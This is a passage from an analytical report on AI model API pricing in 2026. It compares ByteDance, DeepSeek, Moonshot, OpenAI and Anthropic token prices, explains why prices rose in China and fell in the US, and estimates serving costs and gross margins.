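| 70% | 29% | 1% | ¥2.88 | ¥1.54 | ¥0.95 |
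| 50% | 49% | 1% | ¥3.84 | ¥2.05 | ¥1.54 |
| None | 99% | 1% | ¥6.24 | ¥3.33 | ¥3.03 |
| 70% | 20% | 10% | ¥5.04 | ¥2.69 | ¥1.22 |

Seed2.1 Pro's average price rises by ¥0.48 for every ten percentage points of input that miss the cache. At a 50% hit rate, the average is almost double the advertised price. More output raises it even faster. The first and last rows of the table differ most in output, and the last row's price is two and a half times the first's.

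The combined cost 张 gave, ¥1.96, was nearly double the ¥1.05 that the same mix would have cost on Seed2.0 Pro with short prompts. 张 described it as a fall, which is true only in comparison with Seed2.0 Pro's rates for prompts above 128,000 tokens, at which the mix would have cost ¥3.15.

Heavy caching also widens DeepSeek's price advantage. Seed2.1 Pro cost about twice as much as V4-Pro with nothing in the cache, but five times as much at the mix ByteDance chose, because ByteDance charged 48 times as much as DeepSeek for a cache hit.

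### Nearly 80% cheaper than Claude

ByteDance also said that Seed2.1 Pro cost nearly 80% less to use than Claude Opus 4.6, according to 凤凰网科技's *豆包大模型2.1 Pro发布* (2026). The trade newspaper 中国电子报 described this as getting five times as many tokens for the same budget.

The claim is well supported. Opus 4.6 cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, so Seed2.1 Pro's list prices were 82% lower. With the token mix used to calculate the ¥1.96 figure, Opus would cost about ¥8.15 per million tokens. Seed2.1 Pro would then be 76% cheaper, or 78% if the customer also pays Anthropic's surcharge for storing the new input.

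In February, Seed2.0 Pro was 91% cheaper than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the same list price as Opus 4.6. Relative to Claude's price, ByteDance's flagship cost about twice as much in June as in February.

ByteDance's discount relative to OpenAI grew even though ByteDance nearly doubled its price, because OpenAI raised its own by a larger proportion. At the usual blend, GPT-5.2 had cost 5.2 times as much as Seed2.0 Pro, while GPT-5.5 cost 6.4 times as much as Seed2.1 Pro.

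### Did rivals respond to Seed2.0?

After ByteDance's first Doubao launch in May 2024, Alibaba and Baidu cut their prices within a week. After Seed2.0, only Alibaba's Qwen3.5 came that soon, two days later. That was enough time to change a price, so Alibaba may have taken ByteDance's into account. But Chinese companies were already rushing to release models before the holiday, and Alibaba would probably have launched Qwen3.5 that week anyway.

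The later cuts followed DeepSeek much more closely. Jungco, citing the South China Morning Post, describes them as responses to V4. Xiaomi named no competitor in its notice, but Lei Jun compared the new prices with DeepSeek's, and Tencent Cloud was selling DeepSeek's own model. There is no sign that any of these companies named Seed2.0 as a reason. DeepSeek waited ten weeks, launched V4-Pro at more than twice Seed2.0 Pro's price, and then cut the price.

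## July to September 2026: Chinese prices rise while some American prices fall

DeepSeek called its V4-Pro prices of May 2026 permanent, but on 16 August it raised output prices to between two and five times their old level, depending on the hour. Moonshot had already launched Kimi K3 at almost four times the output price of its predecessor. Over the same weeks, OpenAI cut the prices of three models, Google introduced one at half price and Anthropic cancelled a planned increase. By late September, OpenAI's new small model cost less per token than DeepSeek's.

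### Kimi K3

Moonshot released K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 17 July. In China it charged ¥20 for input, ¥100 for output and ¥2 for cache hits per million tokens, according to Huxiu's *K3涨价5倍、估值半年翻7倍* (2026). The fivefold increase in that headline compares K3 with K2.5, whose output cost ¥21. Output from K2.6, K3's direct predecessor, cost ¥27 according to Huxiu's *Kimi涨价、OpenAI降价* (2026), so K3's output price was about 3.7 times that of K2.6.

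Kimi (2026), Moonshot's own website, gives the dollar prices as $3 for input, $15 for output and $0.30 for cache hits. The blended price was $6, the same as Claude Sonnet 4.5's at the end of 2025. The Standard reported a "hybrid" price of only $2.3, which was still a record for a Chinese model, ahead of $1.4 for Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max and $0.9 for Zhipu's GLM-5.2. That figure fits the agent-like 7:2:1 mix:

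0.7 × $0.30 + 0.2 × $3 + 0.1 × $15 = $2.31

Moonshot could charge this much partly because K3 was good. Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world, behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, and K3's output cost half as much as Sol's and 30% as much as Fable's. According to The Paper's *Kimi K3再引关注，瑞银：中国模型的结构性成本优势有望长期保持* (2026), UBS analyst Xiong Wei told reporters on 24 July that K3's price showed a really good model can command a premium.

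Moonshot was also short of servers. Requests in the first 48 hours came so close to its capacity that it stopped selling new subscriptions, according to Huxiu's *Kimi刚登顶，就跟Anthropic学坏了* (2026). At least at first, it could not have served many more customers at a lower price. Other companies could host K3 because its weights were open, but a model that large needs a lot of hardware, which probably limited how many could undercut Moonshot.

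### DeepSeek's August increase

DeepSeek warned customers on 6 August that it would soon raise its API prices, probably by a large amount. TechNode's *DeepSeek Plans Significant API Price Increases* (2026) reported the notice that day, although Huxiu's later commentary dates it to 11 August. DeepSeek published the new rates on 13 August, and they took effect on 16 August. The table gives output prices per million tokens from Rai's report.

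| Model | Old price | New price, peak hours | New price, off-peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash | $0.28 | $1.32 (4.7 times) | $0.66 (2.4 times) |
| V4-Pro | $0.87 | $3.96 (4.6 times) | $1.98 (2.3 times) |

Rai describes the peak-hour pricing as new, but Zhang (2026) reported a week earlier, in *DeepSeek to increase prices for AI services*, that DeepSeek already charged double at peak times. If Zhang is right, V4-Pro's peak price rose from $1.74, and customers paid about 2.3 times as much as before at all hours.

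Peak hours make up 35 of the 168 hours in a week, so a customer who used V4-Pro evenly around the clock would have paid an average of $2.39 for output. Most American customers could easily avoid the peak rate, because in New York the peak hours run from 9 p.m. to midnight and from 2 to 6 a.m. In London the second block lasts until 11 a.m., so an office there would pay double for part of each morning.

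V4-Pro's peak price was 14% above the $3.48 that DeepSeek had charged at the April launch, and its off-peak price was 43% below. In June, V4-Pro's blended price was less than a third of that of ByteDance's Seed2.1 Pro. At the new peak rates, with input at $1.32, it was $1.98, compared with about $1.76 for Seed2.1 Pro at its June price. V4-Pro was still much cheaper off-peak, and probably also for agents that reuse most of their input, because DeepSeek charged far less for cache hits.

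DeepSeek said that it was changing prices "to allocate resources more reasonably". Higher peak rates encourage customers to move work to quieter hours, but that doesn't explain why the off-peak price more than doubled, since a company with idle machines at night would normally keep that price low. Demand may have outgrown DeepSeek's capacity at all hours. Xiong said that most Chinese providers lacked the computing power to meet demand, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI's Cost Advantage Keeps Growing, UBS Securities Says*. Industry experts cited by Zhang also expected the finished version of V4-Pro to increase demand.

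DeepSeek also had financial reasons. It was raising money and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Rai points out that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, now had to consider investors' expectations. Moonshot was preparing a share sale as well. The available reports don't show how much each pressure contributed.

In September, DeepSeek reversed a small part of the increase with a new model, V4.1 Flash. It cost $0.30 for input and $1.20 for output at peak times, and half that off-peak, according to *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026). Its peak output price was 9% lower than V4-Flash's had been since August, but even its off-peak price was more than twice what V4-Flash's output cost in July. V4-Pro's prices stayed the same.

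*Chinese AI firms shift toward monetization* (Chen, 2026) described leading Chinese developers as moving away from aggressive price competition, but this was not true of all of them. Franzen's September price table lists Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro at $0.435 and $0.87, the same prices Xiaomi had charged for the previous version since May, when it matched DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's peak output price was now 4.6 times Xiaomi's. The delivery company Meituan was selling LongCat-2.0 at about 60% off. Zhipu, by contrast, charged $1.40 and $4.40 for GLM-5.3, up from $1.00 and $3.20 for GLM-5 in February.

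### The American price cuts

The next table lists the main American price changes in the same period, with input and output prices per million tokens. OpenAI's July prices come from its *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), and its August prices from VeitB's developer forum thread *20% price reduction for GPT 5.6 Sol* (2026). The Sonnet 5 prices come from Anthropic, and the rest from Franzen and Huxiu.

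| Model | Date | Old price | New price | Blended cut | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 30 July | $1, $6 | $0.20, $1.20 | 80% | Efficiency |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30 July | $2.50, $15 | $2, $12 | 20% | Efficiency |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 August | $3, $15 (planned for September) | $2, $10 (unchanged) | 33% below plan | None in the announcement |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August | $1.50, $7.50 (from January 2027) | $0.75, $3.75 (until then) | 50% | None reported |
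| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21 August | $5, $30 | $4, $20 (for at least three months) | 29% | Efficiency |
| GPT-6 Sol | 22 September | $4, $20 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | $2, $10 | 50% | Better inference and caching |
| GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | $0.20, $1.20 (GPT-5.6 Luna) | $0.10, $0.50 | 56% | Better inference and caching |

The largest percentage cuts were to small models. GPT-5.6 Sol was the only model in the table that was a flagship when its price fell, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) calls the new price promotional. Despite sharing the Sol name, GPT-6 Sol was not OpenAI's flagship, because the company had released the more capable GPT-6 Astra earlier in September. None of the cuts applied to Anthropic's Fable 5, the most expensive flagship.

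Sol's output price fell by a smaller percentage than Luna's but by a larger dollar amount, $10 per million tokens compared with $4.80. A company that used Sol heavily might therefore have saved more from Sol's cut.

Anthropic launched Sonnet 5 in June at $2 and $10, with an increase to $3 and $15 due on 1 September. In August it cancelled the increase, leaving the price unchanged. Customers' saving came in June, because the previous version, Sonnet 4.6, had cost $3 and $15. Huxiu says Anthropic wanted to give businesses stable costs, but the company's own note gives no reason, and The Stack reported that Anthropic had not explained the decision.

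Anthropic's larger models became a little cheaper by September. Opus 5 cost $25 for output, the same as earlier Opus models and half as much as Fable 5. The next version, Opus 5.5, cost $4 for input and $20 for output, a fifth less than Opus 4.8.

### Could efficiency explain the cuts?

OpenAI gave some figures for its efficiency gains in July. Work on its serving software had reduced the cost of running the model by 20%, and other experiments had made token generation more than 15% more efficient. If the two gains were separate and applied to the whole cost, the cost per token would have fallen by about 30%:

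1 − 0.80 / 1.15 = 0.30

That is more than enough to explain Terra's 20% price cut and about enough for Sol's 29%. It is far too little to explain Luna's 80% cut, unless Luna had much larger gains that OpenAI did not list or its launch price was well above cost.

The timing is also hard to explain by lower costs alone. OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6 only three weeks earlier, as Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) noted, and must already have had a good idea of what Luna cost to run. The company credited Sol with much of the engineering work, yet didn't change Sol's price until 21 August. Lower costs probably made the cuts easier to afford, but OpenAI still had to decide which customers would benefit and when.

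OpenAI may have cut Luna's price by so much because it wanted more usage. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the company would have so much usage that it did not need very high margins to pay for training, according to Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026). A company with that plan might cut prices even without a new competitor, although cheaper competitors would give it another reason to.

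### The case for Chinese competition

Many journalists and analysts attributed the American price cuts to competition from Chinese models. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) said that the American labs were trying to keep customers who were switching to cheaper alternatives from Chinese companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek. B360 (2026) also described pressure from Chinese models, but noted that some of their makers were raising prices.

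Huxiu's August commentary supports this view by citing Xiong's remark that the momentum of open-source models was forcing global leaders to cut token prices and reset usage limits. But Xiong said this on 24 July, six days before OpenAI cut the prices of Luna and Terra, so she must have been referring to earlier changes, and her remark is not evidence of what caused these cuts.

There is good evidence that American companies were using Chinese models for some work. DoorDash's chief technology officer told Fortune (2026) that the delivery company was moving "lower-level work" to Kimi. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, said that cheaper models were good enough for many routine tasks and could cost up to 50 times less, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Some companies had also begun using software that sends each task to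 whichever model suits it, according to OODA Loop's *The AI Price War Is Here, Piling Pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic*. Such software makes it very easy to switch suppliers.

These customers were mostly moving simple work, which is what OpenAI sold Luna for. That fits the table, where the smallest model had the largest price cut. Budgets were also a problem. Huxiu reports that Uber spent its entire 2026 token budget in the first four months of the year. A company in that position would look for savings from any seller, including American ones.

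Competition from Moonshot and DeepSeek doesn't fully explain the Luna cut. Moonshot's K3 came out 13 days before it, but cost more than twice as much as Luna even at Luna's old price. DeepSeek's V4-Flash was a much closer competitor at $0.14 and $0.28, but it had cost that since April, and OpenAI still launched Luna in July at $1 and $6. DeepSeek began public tests of an improved V4-Flash on 31 July, the day after OpenAI's cut. OpenAI may have expected that release, or may have learned from Luna's first three weeks that customers would not pay so much more for routine work.

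The next table compares the output prices of the two companies' small models.

| Date | OpenAI | DeepSeek, off-peak | DeepSeek, peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 30 July | Luna 5.6: $6 | V4-Flash: $0.28 | $0.28, or $0.56 if Zhang is right |
| 30 July | Luna 5.6: $1.20 | V4-Flash: $0.28 | $0.28, or $0.56 if Zhang is right |
| 16 August | Luna 5.6: $1.20 | V4-Flash: $0.66 | $1.32 |
| 22 September | Luna 6: $0.50 | V4.1 Flash: $0.60 | $1.20 |

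In early July, OpenAI charged 21 times DeepSeek's standard price. By late September, OpenAI's model was cheaper than DeepSeek's at any hour, for both input and output. OpenAI made its second cut to Luna's price after DeepSeek had raised its own prices, so it wasn't just matching DeepSeek's price cuts.

K3 is a better match for Sol. Both were near the top of the rankings, and buyers used both for coding and long agent tasks. Huxiu reports that Artificial Analysis put the average cost per task at about $0.94 for K3 and $1.04 for Sol at its old price. Sol's rates then fell by 20% to 33%, which would bring its cost for the same task to between $0.69 and $0.83, making it cheaper to use than K3.

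DeepSeek announced its increase before Anthropic, Google and OpenAI made their August decisions, which counts against the idea that falling Chinese prices caused those decisions. The American companies could still have been responding to the remaining price gap. Xiong said in September that Chinese API prices averaged 10 to 20% of global rates, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Models Are Winning on Efficiency, Not Subsidies, UBS Securities Says*. V4-Pro was in that range even after DeepSeek's increase and OpenAI's cut, since its off-peak output price was 10% of Sol's and its peak price was 20%.

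### The case for competition among American companies

OpenAI was already considering price cuts on 11 June, five weeks before K3, because it expected Anthropic to lower its prices. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Weighs Significant Price Cuts in Rivalry With Anthropic* (2026) cited people familiar with the discussions, who said nothing had been decided. K3 therefore can't have started the discussions, and although DeepSeek's spring price cuts could have contributed, the report names Anthropic as the reason.

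Later events fit the report fairly well. Anthropic launched Sonnet 5 by the end of June at a third less than Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI then launched Terra, its own mid-tier model, at $2.50 for input and $15 for output. Three weeks later it cut the input price to $2, the same as Sonnet 5's. Anthropic cancelled its planned price increase 11 days later.

Some OpenAI and Anthropic prices matched exactly. In August, OpenAI cut GPT-5.6 Sol to $4 for input and $20 for output, below Opus 5's output price of $25. Anthropic then charged the same prices for Opus 5.5. GPT-6 Sol cost $2 and $10, which Franzen notes was the price of Sonnet 5. Two matches within about a month suggest that each company was watching the other's prices, although any single match could easily be a coincidence because companies like round numbers.

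OpenAI and Anthropic share more potential customers with each other than with the Chinese companies. A bank that will not send its data to a Chinese company can still switch between GPT and Claude, and so can a software company that needs the best model for its hardest work. In its July announcement, OpenAI claimed that Luna did better than Fable 5 on a test of professional work and cost almost 99% less per task. It did not mention a Chinese model. This suggests that OpenAI wanted to attract Anthropic's customers, though a comparison with V4-Flash would also have made Luna's price look much less impressive.

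Other American companies also put pressure on prices. In July, SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 at Luna's original price, and Meta released Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model with low prices for developers. Google released its half-price Gemini 3.7 Flash two weeks after OpenAI's first cuts. At $0.75 and $3.75, it cost far more than Luna did after its price cut but much less than Terra, so Google may have been aiming at customers who needed something in between.

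Reuters' *OpenAI cuts developer pricing for frontier GPT-5.6 Sol model* (2026) named both Anthropic and Chinese models as growing competition for OpenAI, and the evidence supports including both. Rivalry with Anthropic better explains the mid-tier prices, because the timing, products and customers all fit. Chinese competition is a more persuasive explanation for Luna's price, because customers were moving the kind of routine work Luna was built for to cheap Chinese models. The two explanations account for Sol's price about equally well.

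### Was Seed2.0 part of the pressure?

Very little connects the American cuts to Seed2.0. OpenAI first cut GPT-5.6 prices 166 days after ByteDance released Seed2.0, and by then ByteDance had moved on to the more expensive Seed2.1. Accounts of the price war name other companies. Axios mentions Kimi K3 and DeepSeek, and Fortune (2026) discusses Z.ai, Moonshot and Meituan. Franzen's September comparison lists models from six Chinese companies but none from ByteDance, although Seed2.0 Pro's overseas price would have placed it near the middle of the list.

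American companies could also get the open-weight Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 from a U.S. host, but not Seed2.0. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore had much less reason to worry about losing customers to ByteDance.

The strongest argument against Seed2.0's influence is that BytePlus charged as much for Lite and Pro as American companies charged for their small models. Google's discounted Gemini 3.7 Flash cost more than Seed2.0 Pro did overseas.

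The closest match is between GPT-6 Luna, at $0.10 and $0.50, and Seed2.0 Mini, which BytePlus had sold for $0.10 and $0.40 since the spring. But Meta also had an offer at $0.10 and $0.20, and nothing suggests that OpenAI set Luna's price in response to Mini.

Seed2.0 could still have had an indirect effect by adding to price competition inside China, but the evidence for that is also weak, because DeepSeek and Moonshot both launched flagships that cost more than Seed2.0 Pro. The American cuts had a clearer effect on Seed2.0 than Seed2.0 had on American prices. From 30 July, a foreign developer could buy GPT-5.6 Luna for $0.20 and $1.20, less than BytePlus's price of $0.25 and $2.00 for Seed2.0 Lite.

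## What it costs to run these models, and who makes money

DeepSeek kept about 83% of its API revenue after direct running costs in the first seven months of 2026, when its prices were among the lowest on the market. A low price therefore doesn't necessarily mean a loss on each token. ByteDance has published no comparable figure for Seed2.0, so outsiders have to estimate whether its prices cover its running costs from what other models cost to run.

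### What sets the cost of a token

Most large Chinese models divide their parameters into groups called experts and use only a few groups for each token. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters per token, or 3.7%, according to *Kimi K3 DGX B300 Inference Benchmark* (2026) by Openzeka, a Turkish distributor of Nvidia hardware. DeepSeek's V4-Pro uses 49 billion of about 1.6 trillion, or 3.1%, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* by SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm. The computation for each token depends on the number of parameters used, so K3 needs far less computation than its total size suggests.

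Huxiu reports that Chinese models typically use up to 10% of their parameters for each token, and American models 15 to 30%. Anyone can check the figures for open-weight Chinese models, but the American figures are estimates because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their flagship models. The percentage is also a poor guide to cost, since a model that used 20% of 300 billion parameters would do less arithmetic per token than K3.

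Batching, or serving many customers in the same step, can affect the cost of running a model more than the model's design does. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 1.6T* gives these costs for running V4-Pro on Nvidia's B200 chips, at $1.95 per chip-hour.

| Simultaneous requests | Tokens per second for each user | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| About 261 | 50 | $0.20 |
| About 12 | 94 | $2.34 |
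| About 3 | 138 | $5.69 |

Until August, DeepSeek's standard price for V4-Pro's output was $0.87. On these chips, that price would have covered the cost if they handled hundreds of requests at once, but not if they handled only a dozen. Large batches are slower, however. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* compares them to a bus, which is cheap per passenger but slower than a race car. Batching favours any seller with heavy traffic, whether Chinese or American.

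Agents make cache storage important too. In SemiAnalysis's tests of coding agents, the median request to V4 had 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens. SemiAnalysis's *A Brief Overview of Agentic Workloads* explains that most of the input in a long session is repeated, so cache capacity and hit rates largely determine the cost.

DeepSeek has put a lot of effort into caching. It stores text for V4.1 Flash in a file system of roughly 110 petabytes, for three days if the text comes from an agent and seven if it comes from a chatbot, according to 卜 in *DeepSeek全面开源推理框架*. The new model's cache needs a quarter as much fast memory and an eighth as much disk space as the previous generation's, Zhou reports. DeepSeek lowered its prices for cache hits and output when it released the model.

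The choice of chip can outweigh all of these savings. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison* puts the cost of running K3 at $0.11 per million tokens on Nvidia's B300 and $4.85 on the older H200, 44 times as much. The gap is probably this wide because eight H200s don't have enough memory to hold the model. American export controls keep Nvidia's newest chips out of China, which gives American companies an advantage, except where Chinese companies can rent the chips abroad.

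Huxiu also says Chinese companies use their chips more fully and pay less for electricity. It puts average chip utilisation at 40 to 50% across the industry and above 70% at the best Chinese companies, but doesn't name a source. Raising utilisation from 45% to 70% would cut the hardware cost per token by 36%.

Electricity matters much less. If a B300 and its cooling draw two kilowatts and power costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs 16 cents an hour. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* (2026) prices the chip at $2.26 to $3.00 an hour, so halving the price of power would save less than 4% of the chip's hourly price.

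The best evidence for a Chinese cost advantage therefore concerns model design and serving software, and much of it comes from DeepSeek. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, apparently made a similar argument while raising money from investors in May. According to Momentum Works' *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, he said American companies take cost less seriously because they don't have to. Neither he nor DeepSeek has confirmed the recording.

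### DeepSeek's ten-month rule

Zhou reports that Liang also told the investors how DeepSeek sets its API prices. The company aims to recover the cost of its equipment in ten months, and the equipment lasts about five years. If the equipment costs E, then

monthly revenue = E / 10

monthly depreciation = E / 60

gross margin = 1 − (E / 60) / (E / 10) = 1 − 1/6 = 83.3%

Revenue is six times cost, so profit is five times cost, although Zhou and the newsletter writer Linas both call it a sixfold profit. In March 2025, DeepSeek published a theoretical profit of 545% of cost for its V3 and R1 models, or a gross margin of 84.5%. The company warned that its actual revenue was much lower because it charged for only some of its services, according to ThePrint's *China’s DeepSeek claims theoretical cost-profit ratio of 545% per day*.

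The calculation counts only equipment costs. If electricity and maintenance cost a fifth as much as depreciation, and DeepSeek still wanted to recover its equipment costs in ten months, the margin would be 80.6%. The assumed five-year life of the chips affects the margin more. If they became uneconomic after three years, they would bring in only 3.6 times their cost, for a margin of 72%.

DeepSeek's reported results nearly match the leaked rule. 张's *报道：DeepSeek前七个月营收4.75亿元、同比增长10倍，API毛利率达82.9%* relays a report by The Information, based on unnamed sources, that DeepSeek's API business had a gross margin of 82.9% from January to July 2026. The match is partly luck, because DeepSeek changed its models and prices several times in those months. But the rule and the reported margin both suggest that the business earned several times its running costs at the low prices of spring and early summer.

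The company as a whole was much less profitable, with a gross margin of 44.6% on revenue of about ¥475 million. Its direct costs were therefore about ¥263 million, and the API business accounted for at most ¥81 million of that. Most of the remaining ¥182 million probably went on DeepSeek's free chatbot.

DeepSeek also spent about ¥11 billion on AI infrastructure in those seven months, 23 times its revenue, and made a net loss of ¥715 million. To recover that spending in ten months, it would need revenue of ¥1.1 billion a month, but it averaged ¥68 million. Most of the new equipment must have been for research, free users or customers DeepSeek did not yet have.

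The ten-month rule does not easily explain the August price increase. V4-Pro's new off-peak rates were about 80% above the May rates at the usual blend. If the cost per token had stayed the same, the margin would have risen to about 91% and the equipment would have paid for itself in five and a half months. Either new capacity cost DeepSeek much more than the old, or the company had stopped setting prices by cost alone.

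In October, DeepSeek published the code it uses to serve V4.1 Flash, along with some revenue data. One cluster was processing 155 trillion tokens a day and earning $38 per chip-hour at off-peak token prices, according to 刘 (*一张卡每小时收入38美元！DeepSeek开源推理框架并披露账本*, 2026). 龙 reports in *DeepSeek开源推理框架，社媒测算推理毛利率或超95%* that an investment researcher who posts as Zephyr estimated the margin at 84 to 96%, assuming a chip costs between $1.50 and $6 an hour.

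The upper end of Zephyr's margin range is probably too high. 龙 points out that a full account would also need to include the costs of energy, networks, cache storage and maintenance. Under the ten-month rule, $38 of revenue implies a cost of $6.33, which would put the margin just below that range.

### What Kimi K3 costs to run

K3's list price is $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, or $18 for a million of each. Zhou describes an outside estimate that would leave Moonshot almost no profit at that price. In Openzeka's test, a server with eight B300 chips processed about 4.05 million input tokens and 4.05 million output tokens an hour. The rental company Runpod charges $8.99 an hour for one B300, so a million of each would cost

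8 × $8.99 / 4.05 = $17.8

The result depends heavily on the test conditions. Openzeka reached that speed with 32 simultaneous requests. With 64, the same server and software produced 56% more output, although some users waited slightly longer for the first word than Openzeka's one-second target. The rental price matters even more, because a company that runs thousands of chips doesn't pay Runpod's single-chip rate. The table shows the estimate recalculated at SemiAnalysis's highest price, $3.00 an hour.

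| Simultaneous requests | Price per chip-hour | Cost of a million input and a million output tokens | Margin at list price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | $8.99 | $17.8 | 1% |
| 64 | $8.99 | $11.4 | 37% |
| 32 | $3.00 | $5.9 | 67% |
| 64 | $3.00 | $3.8 | 79% |

Even 64 requests is a small batch for K3. The model uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token, so 32 requests make 512 picks. If the picks are spread evenly, the chips load the weights of most of the experts in use for just one request each. Moonshot recommends at least 64 connected chips for commercial use, according to GMI Cloud, which rents out chips. A system of that size can handle far larger batches.

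Openzeka also used prompts of only 128 tokens and warns that its test doesn't represent commercial use. SemiAnalysis tested K3 on the same type of chip with long coding sessions, in which most of the input comes from the cache, and got a cost of $0.10 to $0.14 per million tokens, counting input and output together. Openzeka's result, counted the same way, is about $8.90. SemiAnalysis got a lower figure because its chips cost a quarter to a third as much per hour and each processed about 22 times as many tokens, most of them cached tokens that take little computation.

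Customers also pay much less for cached text, so the running cost should be compared with the average price for this kind of work. At the token mix in Smékal's K3 runs, where the cache supplied 96.3% of the input, the average price is $0.79 per million tokens, which would give Moonshot a margin of 82 to 87%. In SemiAnalysis's tests, output was about 0.5% of the median request. At that share, the average price would be $0.47 per million tokens and the margin 70 to 79%.

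Moonshot may do worse than this, because SemiAnalysis measured B300 chips under steady load. Idle hours or older chips would raise the cost. At SemiAnalysis's cost figure for the older H200, Moonshot would lose money on every coding session.

Artificial Analysis compared seven companies that sell K3 at its low reasoning setting and found none cheaper than Moonshot. Two American hosts, Baseten and Databricks, charged the same as Moonshot. They presumably expect to cover their costs at that price, which counts against the $17.8 estimate. But if K3 cost a fifth of its price to run, one of them might be expected to undercut Moonshot, unless K3's licence terms or a lack of suitable chips prevented that.

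### Margins at other companies

The table sets DeepSeek's margins beside those 张 gives for OpenAI and Anthropic and the one Huxiu gives for Chinese API businesses.

| Company | Period | What the margin covers | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | January to July 2026 | API only | 82.9% |
| DeepSeek | January to July 2026 | Whole company | 44.6% |
| OpenAI | First quarter of 2026 | Whole company | 39% |
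| Anthropic | 2025 | Whole company | 40% |
| Anthropic | 2026, expected | Whole company | 63% |
| Chinese developers | Not stated | API only | 20 to 40% |

张 compares DeepSeek's API margin with the American companies' overall margins and concludes that DeepSeek is far ahead. DeepSeek's overall margin is the better comparison, and it was only slightly above OpenAI's and well below what Anthropic expected for 2026. OpenAI, like DeepSeek, pays to run a chatbot that many people use for free.

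Neither American company's API margin is public. Zephyr puts both at 95% but gives no cost data from either. According to 龙, SemiAnalysis found that Anthropic's Claude Max subscription allows usage that would cost up to 58.6 times the subscription price at API rates. If Anthropic's API margin were 95%, a subscriber who used the full allowance would cost Anthropic almost three times what they paid. Few subscribers use that much, but heavy use by some could pull the company's overall margin well below its API margin.

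Huxiu attributes the range of 20 to 40% for Chinese API businesses to an unnamed research firm. The range could be right for a typical seller even though DeepSeek earns much more. A seller with underused machines or a less efficient model has higher costs but can't charge much more than DeepSeek for similar work.

The accounts of China's listed AI companies are of limited help in working out what they earn per token. MiniMax's listing document describes income from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising as well as API calls, so its overall margin is a poor guide to token prices. Use of its M2 models grew more than sixfold between December 2025 and February 2026, according to Futu, but usage can grow quickly whether a company is making or losing money. Zhipu is also listed, but its price increases in February and April don't show what it earned per token.

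### Did ByteDance sell Seed2.0 at a loss?

ByteDance publishes many figures on how much its models are used. They were processing more than 180 trillion tokens a day in June 2026, up from 50 trillion in December, 张 reports. Volcano Engine also claimed 49.5% of China's public-cloud market for model services, almost the same as IDC's estimate for the first half of 2025. ByteDance had therefore kept its share of a fast-growing market, but Seed2.0's prices had not noticeably increased that share.

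Huxiu, citing Yicai and other outlets, reports that ByteDance was discussing capital spending of up to $70 billion for 2026. The API business alone can't have justified that much spending. If customers had paid Seed2.0 Lite's short-prompt price for all 180 trillion daily tokens, with seven cached input tokens and two uncached ones for each output token, ByteDance's revenue would have been about ¥101 million a day, or ¥37 billion ($5.4 billion) a year. Actual revenue could be higher because Pro costs nearly five times as much, or lower because ByteDance's own apps may account for many of the tokens.

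There are good reasons to suspect a subsidy. ByteDance makes its money from other businesses and could afford years of losses on tokens. Cheap models could also bring customers to Volcano Engine's other cloud services, a likely motive in the 2024 price war. ByteDance nearly doubled the price of its top model four months after launching Seed2.0, as a company might after winning customers with a low price. Lite also cost 3.5 times as much abroad as in China for short prompts, so ByteDance could clearly charge more than its Chinese price.

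But Seed2.0 Pro was too expensive to look like a typical loss leader. Its price was much higher than Doubao 1.8's, and its blended price of ¥6.40 per million tokens was 71% above what DeepSeek charged for V4-Pro from late April. If DeepSeek earned its average API margin on V4-Pro, that model cost about ¥0.64 per million tokens to run, assuming the same mix of tokens. In that case, Seed2.0 Pro would have covered its running costs even if they were nearly ten times as high as V4-Pro's.

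The same comparison is less reassuring for the smaller models. DeepSeek's V4-Flash sold for ¥1.25 at the usual blend, which implies a running cost of about ¥0.21. Lite would have broken even if it cost just over six times as much to run as V4-Flash, and Mini if it cost about three times as much. Both probably covered their running costs too, if ByteDance is anywhere near as efficient as DeepSeek. But ByteDance hasn't published the size of its models, and DeepSeek is unusually good at cutting costs.

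ByteDance's direct cost per million tokens for each Seed2.0 model, including depreciation and idle chip time, would show whether the model covered its running costs. If that cost was above ¥6.40 for Pro, ¥1.35 for Lite or ¥0.65 for Mini, the model lost money on short prompts at the usual blend. Negotiated discounts for large customers would lower those thresholds. Without the cost figures, the evidence suggests that Pro covered its running costs, but it is weaker for Lite and Mini.

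A company that covers its running costs may still lose money, because those costs leave out research, training and salaries. DeepSeek covered its running costs easily and still lost hundreds of millions of yuan.

### How a chip shortage raises prices

A low price brings in more revenue only if the seller has the chips to serve the extra customers. Suppose a company can process 100 trillion tokens a day and charges ¥1 per million, but customers want 150 trillion at that price. It earns ¥100 million a day and has to delay or refuse a third of the requests. If raising the price to ¥1.50 reduces demand to 100 trillion, the company earns ¥150 million a day with the same chips and can serve every request.

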